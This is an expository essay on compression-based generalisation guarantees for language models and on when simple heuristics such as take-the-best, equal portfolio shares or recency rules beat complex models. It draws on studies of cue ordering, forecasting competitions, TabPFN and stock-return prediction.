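The guarantee covers more than word frequencies. On a set of web pages, the best guarantee for a Markov chain, a table of which words tend to follow which, was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues also trained small models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As the researchers stored the weights less precisely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the regular ones. This suggests that memorised material takes up more of a model's bits than learned patterns do.

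### Whether larger models have shorter descriptions

Developers normally give a larger model more training text. One common rule of thumb, which aims to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, is about 20 tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied a sharper bound to models trained in this proportion. They used Pythia, a family of models whose training text and intermediate versions are public. Their bound on the gap is

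C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + q

C is the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and q is the loss added by compression. The gap is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. With 3 bits per weight, C is about 1/9, and Finzi and colleagues put a typical gap at 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. The training loss is around 2.9 bits.

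Both Σ and q fall as models grow, which is the basis for the paper's title. But the first and third terms, which make up about 1.7 of the 1.8 nats, don't fall if every weight takes the same number of bits, because C then stays constant.

For the main part of the gap to shrink, larger models must need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information a model holds from the prequential code, in which Alice and Bob train identical models while she sends him the data. They subtracted the bits needed to send the same data with the finished model from the length of the whole message, which leaves roughly the information the model has absorbed. This grew with about the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large would hold only about twice as much. But the subtraction doesn't produce a message from which Bob could rebuild the model without the data,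 so the result is an estimate and not a proof.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, supply a code that does. In the prequential code, Alice has to send the exact training text, including all its chance details. In the new code, she has a "teacher" model trained on real text, and she and Bob have identical copies of a "student". The student generates a long list of candidate texts, which is the same for both of them. Alice picks a candidate in such a way that her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends only its position in the list. Both copies of the student then train on that text, and the process repeats. Each step takes about

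KL(Q‖P) = sum over texts of Q × log₂(Q/P)

bits, where Q is the probability the teacher gives a text and P the probability the student gives it.

Suppose the texts are coin tosses, and the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 while the teacher gives it 3/4. Sending specific tosses with the student's code takes 1 bit each. Sending any tosses that follow the teacher's probabilities takes about 0.19 bits each in a long batch. When the two models agree, Alice sends almost no bits, so the length of her message depends only on what the student has yet to learn.

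With this code, larger models reached a given loss in fewer bits, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Models with 20 training tokens per weight needed about 1 bit per weight, and this figure fell as the models grew. The resulting guarantees improved with size, up to models with billions of weights. They were also better than those from storing each weight in 4 bits, even assuming that this loses no accuracy.

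The code also changes the argument about ensembles, which seemed to count against short descriptions. When Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight models on the same generated text, larger ensembles reached the same loss with shorter messages.

This supports the view that the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. However, the descriptions are short only for a receiver who can retrain the whole model. Qiu and colleagues say that larger models compress better partly because more computation goes into decoding them, and that small models might also have shorter descriptions if larger ones helped to encode their training data. Part of the apparent simplicity of large models may therefore come from the choice of coding scheme.

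The same code can detect memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the model's description grew fast enough to outweigh the gain. The guarantee was best after about one pass through the text.

### Measuring complexity without compressing

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures a trained network's complexity by how many nearby settings of its weights work almost as well. In a model that multiplies its input by a + b, only the sum of the two weights matters, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. If we cut the allowed excess loss to a quarter, half of the acceptable settings remain, and specifying one takes one more bit. If the two weights had separate effects on the output, only a quarter would remain, and specifying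 one would take two more bits.

In general, the share of weight settings with excess loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A model with d weights and no redundancy has λ = d/2, and redundancy lowers λ. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that, under certain conditions, a two-part code exists whose excess length grows as λ times the logarithm of the sample size. In this result, λ replaces the number of weights as a measure of effective complexity.

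They then estimated λ at many points during the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. At each point, they also rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Versions with a higher λ needed finer rounding. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The close fit suggests that two very different methods measure something similar. But both quantities rise during training, which would produce some correlation anyway, and Urdshals and colleagues left some points out of the straight-line fits. They also warn that the estimates of λ depend on technical settings and probably differ from the true values. They did not test whether models with a lower λ predict new text better.

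### The copy and the original

A guarantee for a compressed model does not automatically apply to the model people use. The version of GPT-2 with a guarantee wrote broken sentences, while the version without one wrote well. Storing weights less precisely changes a model much less, so the Llama 2 results are for models closer to the originals. In the requential code, the message describes the student, which is a different model from the teacher.

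*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the original model's error by using a simpler stand-in. The bound adds the stand-in's training error, a margin for the number of possible stand-ins, and terms for how much the original's loss could exceed the stand-in's. This guarantee is useful only if the stand-in is both simple and almost as good as the original. If simplifying a model removes much of its ability, the bound can't account for the lost ability.

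The token-level bounds also cover only new continuations of passages in the training text, not new passages. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that this is still informative because most passages could continue in many ways. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity being bounded had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. However, this evidence comes from a few related models and is not part of the guarantee.

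The bounds show that a model which fits a lot of text and compresses well must generalise, but they don't explain why training produces such a model. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own results.

### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" correctly labels 990 of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. If the rule takes 10 bits to state, the Occam bound puts its true error below about 8%. For a 1,000-bit rule about the animals' shapes, the bound is about 59%, even if that rule makes no mistakes on the 1,000 photographs. Yet the short rule gets every photograph of a cow on a beach wrong. This doesn't contradict the bound, which only covers photographs from the same source as the original 1,000.

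In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues described many failures of this kind as "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a rule that works on test cases similar to the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, in 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. The networks were often less accurate on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

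In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues tested whether a preference for simplicity could cause such failures. They built data sets in which a simple feature and several more complex ones each predicted the label. Networks often relied on the simple feature alone. When the researchers scrambled that feature in the test cases, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the complex features still predicted the label. Mingard and colleagues cite this work when they warn that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex rules hard to find.

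A network that relies on a shortcut can still have learned other features. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Wilson studied networks that classified birds partly by whether the background was land or water. They retrained only the last layer, on a small set of photographs in which the background didn't indicate the species. The networks then did well even on birds in unusual surroundings, so the earlier layers must already have learned to recognise features of the birds.

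## Which kind of simplicity makes a rule predict well

A company can identify customers who have stopped buying by fitting a statistical model of how often people buy and when they drop out, or by assuming that anyone who has bought nothing for about nine months has stopped. In 2008 Wübben and Wangenheim tested both methods on customers of a clothing retailer, an airline and a music seller. Over the next 40 weeks, the rule, with cut-offs suggested by experienced managers, correctly classified 83% of the clothing retailer's customers, compared with 75% for the model. For the airline, the rule classified 77% correctly and the model 74%, and for the music seller both classified 77% correctly.

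Brighton and Gigerenzer cite this as a success for simplicity, but the rule is simple in every sense. It is short, uses one input, needs almost no computation and has a single number to set. We can't tell from its success which of these properties made it accurate, or whether it happened to suit these customers' behaviour. To find out, we would need to compare two otherwise similar methods that differ in one respect.

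### Two ways of ordering the same cues

Take-the-best scores each cue once, on all the training pairs, and ranks the cues by those scores. The greedy variant that it beat on the German cities starts with the same cue. It then rescores the remaining cues using only the pairs that are still tied, picks the best, and repeats this until it has placed every cue.

Both methods produce a rule made up of an order of the cues and a direction for each, and people would apply the two rules in the same way. Both methods choose from the same set of possible rules, so there is no reason to expect a code for that set to give one method shorter descriptions than the other. Penalties that count parameters are also the same for both.

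Take-the-best is no simpler than a linear model when measured by capacity, either. Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that the capacity of the set of lexicographic rules, which includes take-the-best, equals the number of cues, which is nine for the German cities. A weighted sum of nine cues compared with a fixed threshold has the same capacity.

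The greedy order usually fits the known cases better than the plain order. Şimşek and Buckmann quote an earlier analysis of the German cities in which the best possible order got 75.8% of the pairs right, the greedy order 75.6%, the plain order 74.2% and a random order 70.0%. Yet the greedy order did worse than the plain order on unseen cities. The two rules are equally long, so length can't explain the difference, and the Occam bound would have favoured the greedy rule for its lower training error.

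The plain order also did better on many data sets other than the German cities. Şimşek and Buckmann compared it with the greedy order on 63 data sets as the training sample grew. In 35, the plain order was better at some sample sizes and never worse. In four, the greedy order was better at some sizes and never worse. In two, each was better at some sizes. The methods didn't differ in the other 22, mostly because a numerical cue came first and decided nearly every pair. The plain order's advantage is modest, though, and both methods averaged 74.3% when trained on half the objects.

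### An environment that favours the greedy method

Brighton and Gigerenzer looked for the cause in two invented environments. In the first, which they call "binary", the cues are the digits of a binary number and the objects' sizes follow the numbers. With three cues there are eight objects, listed here from the largest down:

| Object | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
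| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Checking the cues from left to right always picks the larger object, just as comparing two numbers digit by digit does. Any other order leads to mistakes. For example, if cue 3 came before cue 2, the rule would wrongly pick B over C.

Each cue separates 16 of the 28 pairs. Cue 1 is right in all 16, cue 2 in 12 and cue 3 in 10, so their validities are 1, 0.75 and 0.625. Someone who knew all eight objects could order the cues correctly from the plain validities. The greedy method gives the same order. Among the 12 pairs that tie on cue 1, cue 2 is right in all 8 that it separates and cue 3 in 6 of the 8 that it separates, so the difference between their validities grows from 0.125 to 0.25.

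The wider margin matters when some objects are missing from the sample. The next table shows the validities for a learner who has seen every object except G.

| Pairs used for scoring | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs (plain) | 12/12 = 1 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Pairs tied on cue 1 (greedy) | none | 6/6 = 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The plain method now puts cue 3 ahead of cue 2, so it wrongly prefers F to G when G appears. It also compares B and C wrongly, although both were in the sample. The greedy method keeps the right order. The same happens if B is the missing object. If any of the other six is missing, both methods find the right order.

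This is variance in miniature. The plain method has no bias here, since with all the data it makes no mistakes, but its order depends on which objects the sample contains. In Brighton and Gigerenzer's simulation with six cues, take-the-best also reached perfect accuracy in the end, but did worse than the greedy variant on the way there. (Their text gives 32 objects for this simulation, but six binary digits make 64.)

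The result is awkward for the fast-and-frugal programme, which had explained take-the-best's success by its match with noncompensatory environments, where no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one. The binary environment is noncompensatory, yet a rival that checks cues in the same noncompensatory way learns faster there. Brighton and Gigerenzer accept this, but argue that the match guarantees low bias for someone who already knows the cue validities, not low variance for someone who has to estimate them.

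### An environment that favours take-the-best

The second environment is named after the psychologist Louis Guttman's scales. If there are eight objects and seven cues, object A has none of the features, B has only the first, C has the first two, and so on up to H, which has all seven. Every cue has a validity of 1, because whenever two objects differ on a cue, the one with the feature is larger. The learner can check the cues in any order and still choose correctly, as long as it knows which value of each cue indicates the larger object.

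The two methods can therefore differ only in how well they learn directions. Suppose the sample consists of A, D and H. The plain method scores each cue on all three pairs. Each of the seven cues separates at least one pair, so the method learns all seven directions.

The greedy method might start with cue 1, which separates A from D and H, and then pick cue 4, which separates D from H. No pairs are then left. If the method takes directions from the remaining pairs, as Şimşek and Buckmann's version does, it has no evidence about the other five cues. It then has to guess between F and G, which differ only on cue 6, while the plain method correctly chooses G. In this environment, a greedy learner with n sampled objects can learn at most n − 1 directions. The plain method learns the direction of every cue that separates the smallest sampled object from the largest.

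In the simulation, with 33 objects and 32 cues, take-the-best clearly beat the greedy variant. The difference again came from variance, because the directions that the greedy method learned depended on the sample. One sentence in the paper swaps the two environments, but its graphs clearly show that take-the-best's variance was low in the ladder environment and high in the binary one.

Brighton and Gigerenzer conclude that take-the-best succeeds by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. Every estimate then uses the whole sample, whereas the greedy method bases each new estimate on fewer pairs than the last. Real features often occur together, as on the ladder; a large city, for example, is likely to have a university, an airport and a football team. This may be why ignoring the dependence between cues works on so many real data sets, although nobody has shown how closely those data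 sets resemble either extreme.

Naive Bayes ignores the same dependencies but uses every cue, and it seems to have done well for the same reason. It won a competition to predict who would buy insurance, and Van der Putten and Van Someren later found that the differences between the entries came overwhelmingly from variance. A method can therefore benefit from ignoring dependencies while still using every cue.

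The greedy comparison supports Brighton and Gigerenzer's view that variance explains more than Occam's razor does, but it only rules out shortness as the explanation for this particular difference. Because it holds the set of rules fixed, it doesn't test what happens when one set is much larger than another. A large set of possible rules can still raise variance, and restricting the set to short rules can still lower it.

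### Whether less computation is the answer

The rule that takes the least computation to learn is not always the most accurate. The greedy method needs more computation than take-the-best, but it predicted better in Brighton and Gigerenzer's binary environment. Brighton and Gigerenzer still suggest that computational complexity is the relevant kind here. Preferring rules that take less computation to learn would also fit Domingos's proposal to judge a rule by the search that produced it.

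*Simple Trees in Complex Forests* (Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder, 2016) describes a stronger method. It starts with no information about which cues are useful, draws a cue order and cue directions at random, and tests the resulting rule on a small part of the training data. If the rule gets enough answers right, the cues that helped become more likely to come early in the next draw. After many rounds, the method draws many rules and combines their votes on each new pair.

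Schulz and colleagues tested a group of voting rules, each of the take-the-best kind, on the German cities data, with training sets from 5% to 90% of the data. The group consistently beat take-the-best, which in turn beat the tree-growing method CART. But the group took far more computation to learn than a single rule and would take longer to describe. On simulated data, as the researchers demanded better rules, the number of rules the program had to try rose faster than exponentially, while accuracy rose much more slowly.

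On the data set that made take-the-best famous, the greedy method predicted worse than take-the-best despite computing more, while the voting method computed far more than either and predicted better. Variance explains both results. The greedy method's cue order becomes less stable because it rescores cues on fewer and fewer pairs, while the voting method gets a more stable answer by averaging over many orders.

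This result also supports the Bayesian critics. The voting method approximates Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible cue order and uses them all to make a prediction. It improved on take-the-best using only the rules that take-the-best chooses from, which suggests that committing to a single order wastes information. However, the evidence comes from one data set, and the method has settings that its designers had to choose.

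### The cost of learning a cheap rule

Even if needing little computation doesn't make a rule accurate, it might be a good reason to use the rule. Critics reply that take-the-best only seems to save computation, because it is easy to apply only after someone has done the computation needed to learn it. Michael Dougherty and colleagues made this argument in 2008, citing Juslin and Persson's count of 30,627 comparisons.

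Schmitt and Martignon proved that finding the cue order with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A computer can check every order of nine cues, but 20 cues have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders.

Schmitt and Martignon proved that even a good approximation is hard by using the problem of finding the smallest committee that includes a member of every group in a list of overlapping groups. They showed how to turn any such problem into a set of paired comparisons, so that a cue order with k mistakes yields a committee of at most k people, and vice versa. A fast method for ordering cues would therefore also solve the committee problem. Computer scientists already knew that no fast method can guarantee a committee within any fixed multiple of the smallest size unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is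 also quick to solve. Under the same condition, no fast method can guarantee a cue order within any fixed multiple of the fewest possible mistakes.

The greedy method is fast, and it always finds an order without mistakes if one exists. Take-the-best may not, as the sample without G shows. When every order of the n cues makes some mistakes, however, the greedy method makes n/2 times the minimum number on some problems, though never more than n times.

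The programme's answer is that nobody needs the best order. Scoring each cue once takes time proportional to the number of comparisons, and a few comparisons go a long way. Şimşek and Buckmann worked this out for two cues whose directions the learner already knows, with success rates p and q, where p is the larger. If e₃ is the probability of ranking them correctly, the probability of judging a new pair correctly with the cue ranked first is

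e₄ = p·e₃ + q(1 − e₃)

When p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the learner ranks the cues correctly with probability 0.60 after one comparison on which both give a prediction, and e₄ is 0.72. After three such comparisons, the probability is 0.70 and e₄ is 0.74, out of a maximum of 0.80. Across all the plotted values of p and q, three comparisons gave at least 91% of the better cue's accuracy. The learner is most likely to misrank the cues when they are almost equally good, and the mistake then hardly reduces accuracy.

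This is a convincing reply to the figure of 30,627. The NP-completeness result is an even weaker objection, because it concerns the order that best fits known cases. Finding that order would mean doing the most thorough search possible, and Şimşek and Buckmann doubt that the order would generalise well.

The reply is weaker when people learn their cue orders and directions from others, which according to the programme they often do. The person using the rule then needs less experience of their own, but somebody still had to gather that experience, as the ancestors of Zador's newborn colt did.

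### A learner that pays for every bit

One experiment connects heuristics directly with description length. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to learn new comparison tasks and penalised it for complexity. In each task, the network used four numerical cues to predict which of two options scored higher. It made ten comparisons and received the right answer after each. The weights of the cues changed from task to task, so the network had to learn a general procedure for estimating them from a few examples.

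Training minimised

prediction loss + β × (bits needed to describe the network)

When β is zero, the network comes close to ideal Bayesian inference. Binz and colleagues penalise each bit rather than setting a fixed limit, and a larger β increases the penalty. The bits describe the procedure that estimates the weights, not the rule it produces.

The training had three conditions. In the first, the cues came in order of importance, and the network penalised for description length learned to use only the top one. In the second, all the cues were related to the outcome in the same direction, and the network learned to weight them equally. In the third, the cues had neither property, and it used weighted combinations of them, as a regression would. The single-cue rule isn't quite take-the-best, because numerical cues almost never tie and the network never had to look for a second cue to break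 a tie.

The network with no penalty on description length somewhat favoured the same heuristics at the start of each task, but moved away from them as it saw more examples. Scarce data therefore produced some preference for heuristics even without the penalty, and the penalty made that preference last.

Binz and colleagues then gave students the same kinds of task, presented as a sports contest between aliens.

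| What participants knew | Result |
|---|---|
| Order of importance | 23 of 28 fitted best by the single-cue rule |
| Directions | 24 of 24 fitted best by equal weights |
| Neither (two cues only) | 22 of 27 fitted best by the network that paid for bits |

The third experiment used two cues because many participants had done little better than guessing with four. In all three experiments, people whose choices matched a more heavily penalised network answered faster.

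These results are unusually clear about when people use which heuristic, a question that critics had accused the programme of leaving open. But the heuristics were compared with a weak alternative. The ideal Bayesian model wasn't given the order or the directions of the cues, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In the second experiment, no competitor resembled Parpart and colleagues' half-ridge model, which is given the directions and has a prior of moderate strength. People may have been using a similar strategy.

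The experiment also doesn't show that short procedures predict better. The network was trained on as many tasks as it needed, so the penalty for using more bits wasn't there to prevent overfitting, and using fewer bits meant losing some accuracy. On this account, people use heuristics because they get the most accuracy from limited storage. That favours the older view, that heuristics trade accuracy for effort, over Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort. Studies of memory also favour the older view. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer classified 72% of participants as users of take-the-best when their working memory was under heavy load, and 56% when it wasn't.

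The heuristic a theory produces depends on what the theory penalises. Falk Lieder and colleagues penalised each step of computation, and their model produced take-the-best. With Bogdan's penalty on commitment, the best policy is take-the-best for someone unsure how reliable the cues are and tallying for someone who is fairly sure. By contrast, Binz and colleagues' network weighted cues equally when it was given their directions but not their importance. Each theory gives a reason for simplifying, but none of these reasons is that a shorter rule is more likely to be right.

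## How much data and how stable a world each side needs

Simple rules tend to be more accurate than complex models when data are scarce and less accurate when data are plentiful, so the choice between them depends largely on how much data the complex model needs to catch up. Parpart and colleagues found such a crossover in one of Czerlinski's data sets, which covers 22 houses and ten cues, such as the number of bedrooms and the current taxes. They trained take-the-best and ordinary regression to predict which of two houses had sold for more, using some of the 231 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Take-the-best was more accurate with 20 training pairs, and regression was more accurate with 100.

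These figures don't transfer easily to other problems. Twenty random pairs already include about 19 of the 22 houses, so the methods were mostly tested on new pairs of houses already in the sample. The regression was also at a disadvantage because it had only yes-or-no cues and its weights were unconstrained.

### What decides the crossing

In a simplified case, we can calculate the crossing. Suppose a rule ignores k cues that together account for variance B² in the outcome, and the remaining noise has variance σ². Ignoring the cues adds B² to the rule's squared error. Ordinary regression uses them, but has to estimate k weights from n cases. If the cues follow bell curves, this adds kσ²/(n − k − 1) on average. The two costs are equal when

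n = k + 1 + kσ²/B²

| Cues | Share of variation they explain | Cases at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21 |
| 10 | 10% | 101 |
| 15 | 5% | 301 |
| 15 | 1% | 1,501 |

Whether a sample is small or large therefore depends on the number of cues and the amount of noise. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that models of financial returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variation. With monthly data, the last two rows of the table correspond to 25 and 125 years of data.

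### Equal shares

Investors face this problem when they divide money among assets. Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to find the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return, but his method needs estimates of every asset's average return and volatility, and of how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, that is 350 estimates. The 1/N rule, which puts the same amount into each asset, needs no estimates.

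In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal shares (1/N) with 14 optimising models on seven data sets. As Goldstein and Gigerenzer report, none of the 14 consistently did better. Equal shares ranked first of the 15 methods on certainty-equivalent return, the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. They ranked fifth on the Sharpe ratio, the portfolio's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that excess return. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

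Others blamed how the models estimated returns. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that a few years of returns are a poor guide to an asset's long-run average. When they used longer histories or cruder assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat 1/N. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou mixed 1/N with optimising methods, and the mixture beat 1/N in most of their tests. Like Parpart and colleagues' moderate priors, their mixture pulls the estimates towards the heuristic while still using the data.

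### A network that arrives with experience

The calculation of the crossing assumes a model with no earlier training. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, is a neural network with millions of weights that they had already trained on about 130 million invented tables. To make each table, a program draws a random causal graph, in which some variables influence others, and passes random numbers through it. It then picks some of the variables as cues and one as the outcome. For the first version of TabPFN, from 2022, the program was more likely to draw graphs with few variables and parameters than large ones.

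During training, the network receives some rows of a table with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the others. Its weights then stay fixed. Given a real table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the missing outcomes in a single pass.

This amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, with the table generator as the prior. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time in half of the invented tables and 50% of the time in the other half. Among tables where the cue was right in the first three rows, it is right in the next row 84% of the time, so a network that predicts 84% has the lowest average loss, and Bayes' theorem gives the same probability.

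Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 cues. On average it was more accurate than boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and had long been the standard choice for such data. In classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. In November 2025, TabPFN-2.5 extended the range to 50,000 rows. In February 2026, Jingang Qu and colleagues released TabICLv2, which beat a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 without any tuning. They credited this partly to training it on more varied invented tables.

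These results count against the claim that simple models do better on small samples because they are simple. A suitable prior helps a model learn from a small sample, and a large network can have one. That prior may still favour simple explanations, as it did in the first TabPFN, but the predictor isn't a short rule.

However, most of these "small" tables have hundreds or thousands of rows, while heuristics had their clearest advantage with a few dozen objects or fewer. No published test appears to compare TabPFN with take-the-best or tallying. The nearest evidence comes from Binz and colleagues' network, which was also trained on invented tasks and, without a penalty on description length, moved away from the heuristics within ten comparisons. But its test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks, so it had the right prior, which nobody can guarantee for ten rows of real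 data.

### When more data doesn't help

More data reduce variance, but they help only if the old cases resemble the ones to come. Suppose a quantity rises by one point a month and each monthly reading scatters around its true level. A forecaster predicts next month's level by averaging the last n readings. The average lags behind by (n + 1)/2 points, so the expected squared error is

σ²/n + ((n + 1)/2)²

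where σ is the typical scatter of a reading. If the quantity is steady, the second term disappears.

| Readings averaged | Steady level, scatter of 10 | Rising level, scatter of 10 | Rising level, scatter of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| 6 | 17 | 29 | 12 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 932 | 930 |

When the level is steady, a longer history is always better. When the level rises, six months is the best window if the readings are noisy, but if they are precise, the best of these forecasts repeats the last reading. A model that allowed for a trend would do even better with precise readings, so change favours the simplest rule only when nobody can predict it.

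Flu fits the last column fairly well, because the weekly figures are precise but can change quickly. Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu, which spread in the summer, because its engineers had trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, when flu rose in winter and fell in summer. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the updated model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early tests, the original model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, but correlation ignores a constant error, so predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

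In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor objected that the recency heuristic had been compared with too few alternatives on a single series. None of the alternatives was an epidemiological model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Ben Taieb and Taylor also wanted forecasts to include uncertainty estimates, since hospitals need to know how bad a week could get.

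In 2015, Yang, Santillana and Kou had already described a stronger model in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. It combined searches with recent official figures, and it outperformed both Flu Trends and the rule of repeating the last figure. They refitted it every week on the previous two years of data, so it could follow changes in both flu and searching. Google updated Flu Trends much less often, which may have hurt its accuracy more than its number of variables did.

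A lack of data is also an unlikely explanation for the result of the customer contest. Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the success of the nine-month rule for spotting lapsed customers to its low variance. But the clothing retailer and the airline each supplied data on at least 2,330 customers, and the rival statistical model has only four parameters, which describe the whole customer base, so chance features of the sample should hardly affect them. It is more likely that the model's assumptions about buying were wrong, or that customers changed their habits between the 40 weeks used for fitting and the 40 weeks used for testing, and data on more customers wouldn't have fixed either problem.

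The rule has also succeeded outside shops and airlines. In 2018 Florian Artinger and colleagues tested it on 60 data sets of events that may or may not recur, including hospital admissions and terrorist attacks. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, it predicted more accurately than logistic regression and random forests.

### Forecasting competitions

In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested 22 forecasting methods on 111 business and economic series. A simple method that gave most weight to the latest observations beat more complex ones. Some statisticians didn't believe the result, so Makridakis began holding competitions in which experts could enter their own methods. In the early competitions, complex methods again often did no better than simple ones.

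The M4 forecasting competition of 2018 used 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl won with a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, an old method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The hybrid was nearly 10% more accurate than a benchmark that averaged the forecasts from three kinds of exponential smoothing. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than that benchmark.

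Smyl's network learned from many series at once. Ben Taieb and Taylor explain that such a "global" model can be more complex with less risk of overfitting. Each series may be short, but the model learns from thousands of them.

In the M5 competition of 2020, 5,507 teams forecast sales at ten Walmart stores. The winning team combined boosted trees and was about 22% more accurate than the best benchmark, which was again exponential smoothing. Only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark, so the complex methods gave skilled teams a large advantage but usually didn't help the others beat exponential smoothing.

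The M6 competition, held in 2022 and 2023, moved to financial markets. Every four weeks, teams ranked 100 shares and funds by expected return, estimating each one's chances of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat a benchmark that gave every asset a 20% chance for each fifth. Teams also chose portfolios, and most of these did worse than one split equally among the assets. Returns have hardly any pattern to learn, unlike Walmart's sales, which have weekly patterns that recur across thousands of products.

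Since 2023, companies have also trained large networks on huge collections of time series to forecast new series without further training. Amazon tested its Chronos-2 model on 100 tasks in October 2025. The model reduced the error by nearly half compared with repeating the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same day last week. A combination of standard statistical methods reduced the error by about a fifth compared with the same baseline.

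This experience helps only if the practice problems resemble the new one, and a Bayesian's prior has to meet the same condition. In November 2025 Eghbal Rahimikia and colleagues found that ready-made models of this kind predicted daily stock returns poorly, even after some extra training on those returns. Models trained only on financial data did much better.

### Twelve months of stock returns

Research in finance has also directly challenged the idea that scarce data call for simple models. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argued that analysts should use the largest model they can compute. They reasoned that nobody knows the true relation between returns and their predictors, and that the benefit of approximating it more closely with a large model outweighs the added error from estimating so many weights. Their theory builds on double descent.

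"The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" forecasts the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 standard predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. It turns them into as many as 12,000 "random features", each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. It then fits a regression on the features, using as few as 12 months of data, and tests a strategy that invests according to the forecasts. On data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio was about 0.47 higher than that of holding the market. The strategy also reduced its investment before 14 of 15 recessions.

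Most of the forecasts had larger squared errors than a constant forecast. Kelly and colleagues reply that a trader can profit from forecasts of the wrong size if they tend to get the direction right. Even so, learning anything from 12 months of noisy data was a startling result, and Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counted at least six papers that challenged it.

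Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the large model does. When there are more features than months, the forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

The weight on a past month depends on how closely its predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months comes close to

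exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between their two sets of predictors. At a distance of 0.5, the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. A further calculation allows for the resemblance among the past months themselves.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so last month is usually the most similar to this one, and its return gets the most weight. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent gains or losses will continue. When the predictors are volatile, the distances grow and the weights shrink, so the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel argues that the method produces this strategy whether or not momentum is profitable, and that momentum happened to be profitable in the historical data.

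He tested the explanation in three ways:

- He added an artificial component to the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The model still bet on momentum, and lost money.
- He scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns, but kept their slow movement and the timing of their volatile periods. The strategy earned almost as much as before.
- He wrote a simple rule with steadily declining weights on the last 12 returns, scaled down when the predictors were volatile. It performed about as well as the large model.

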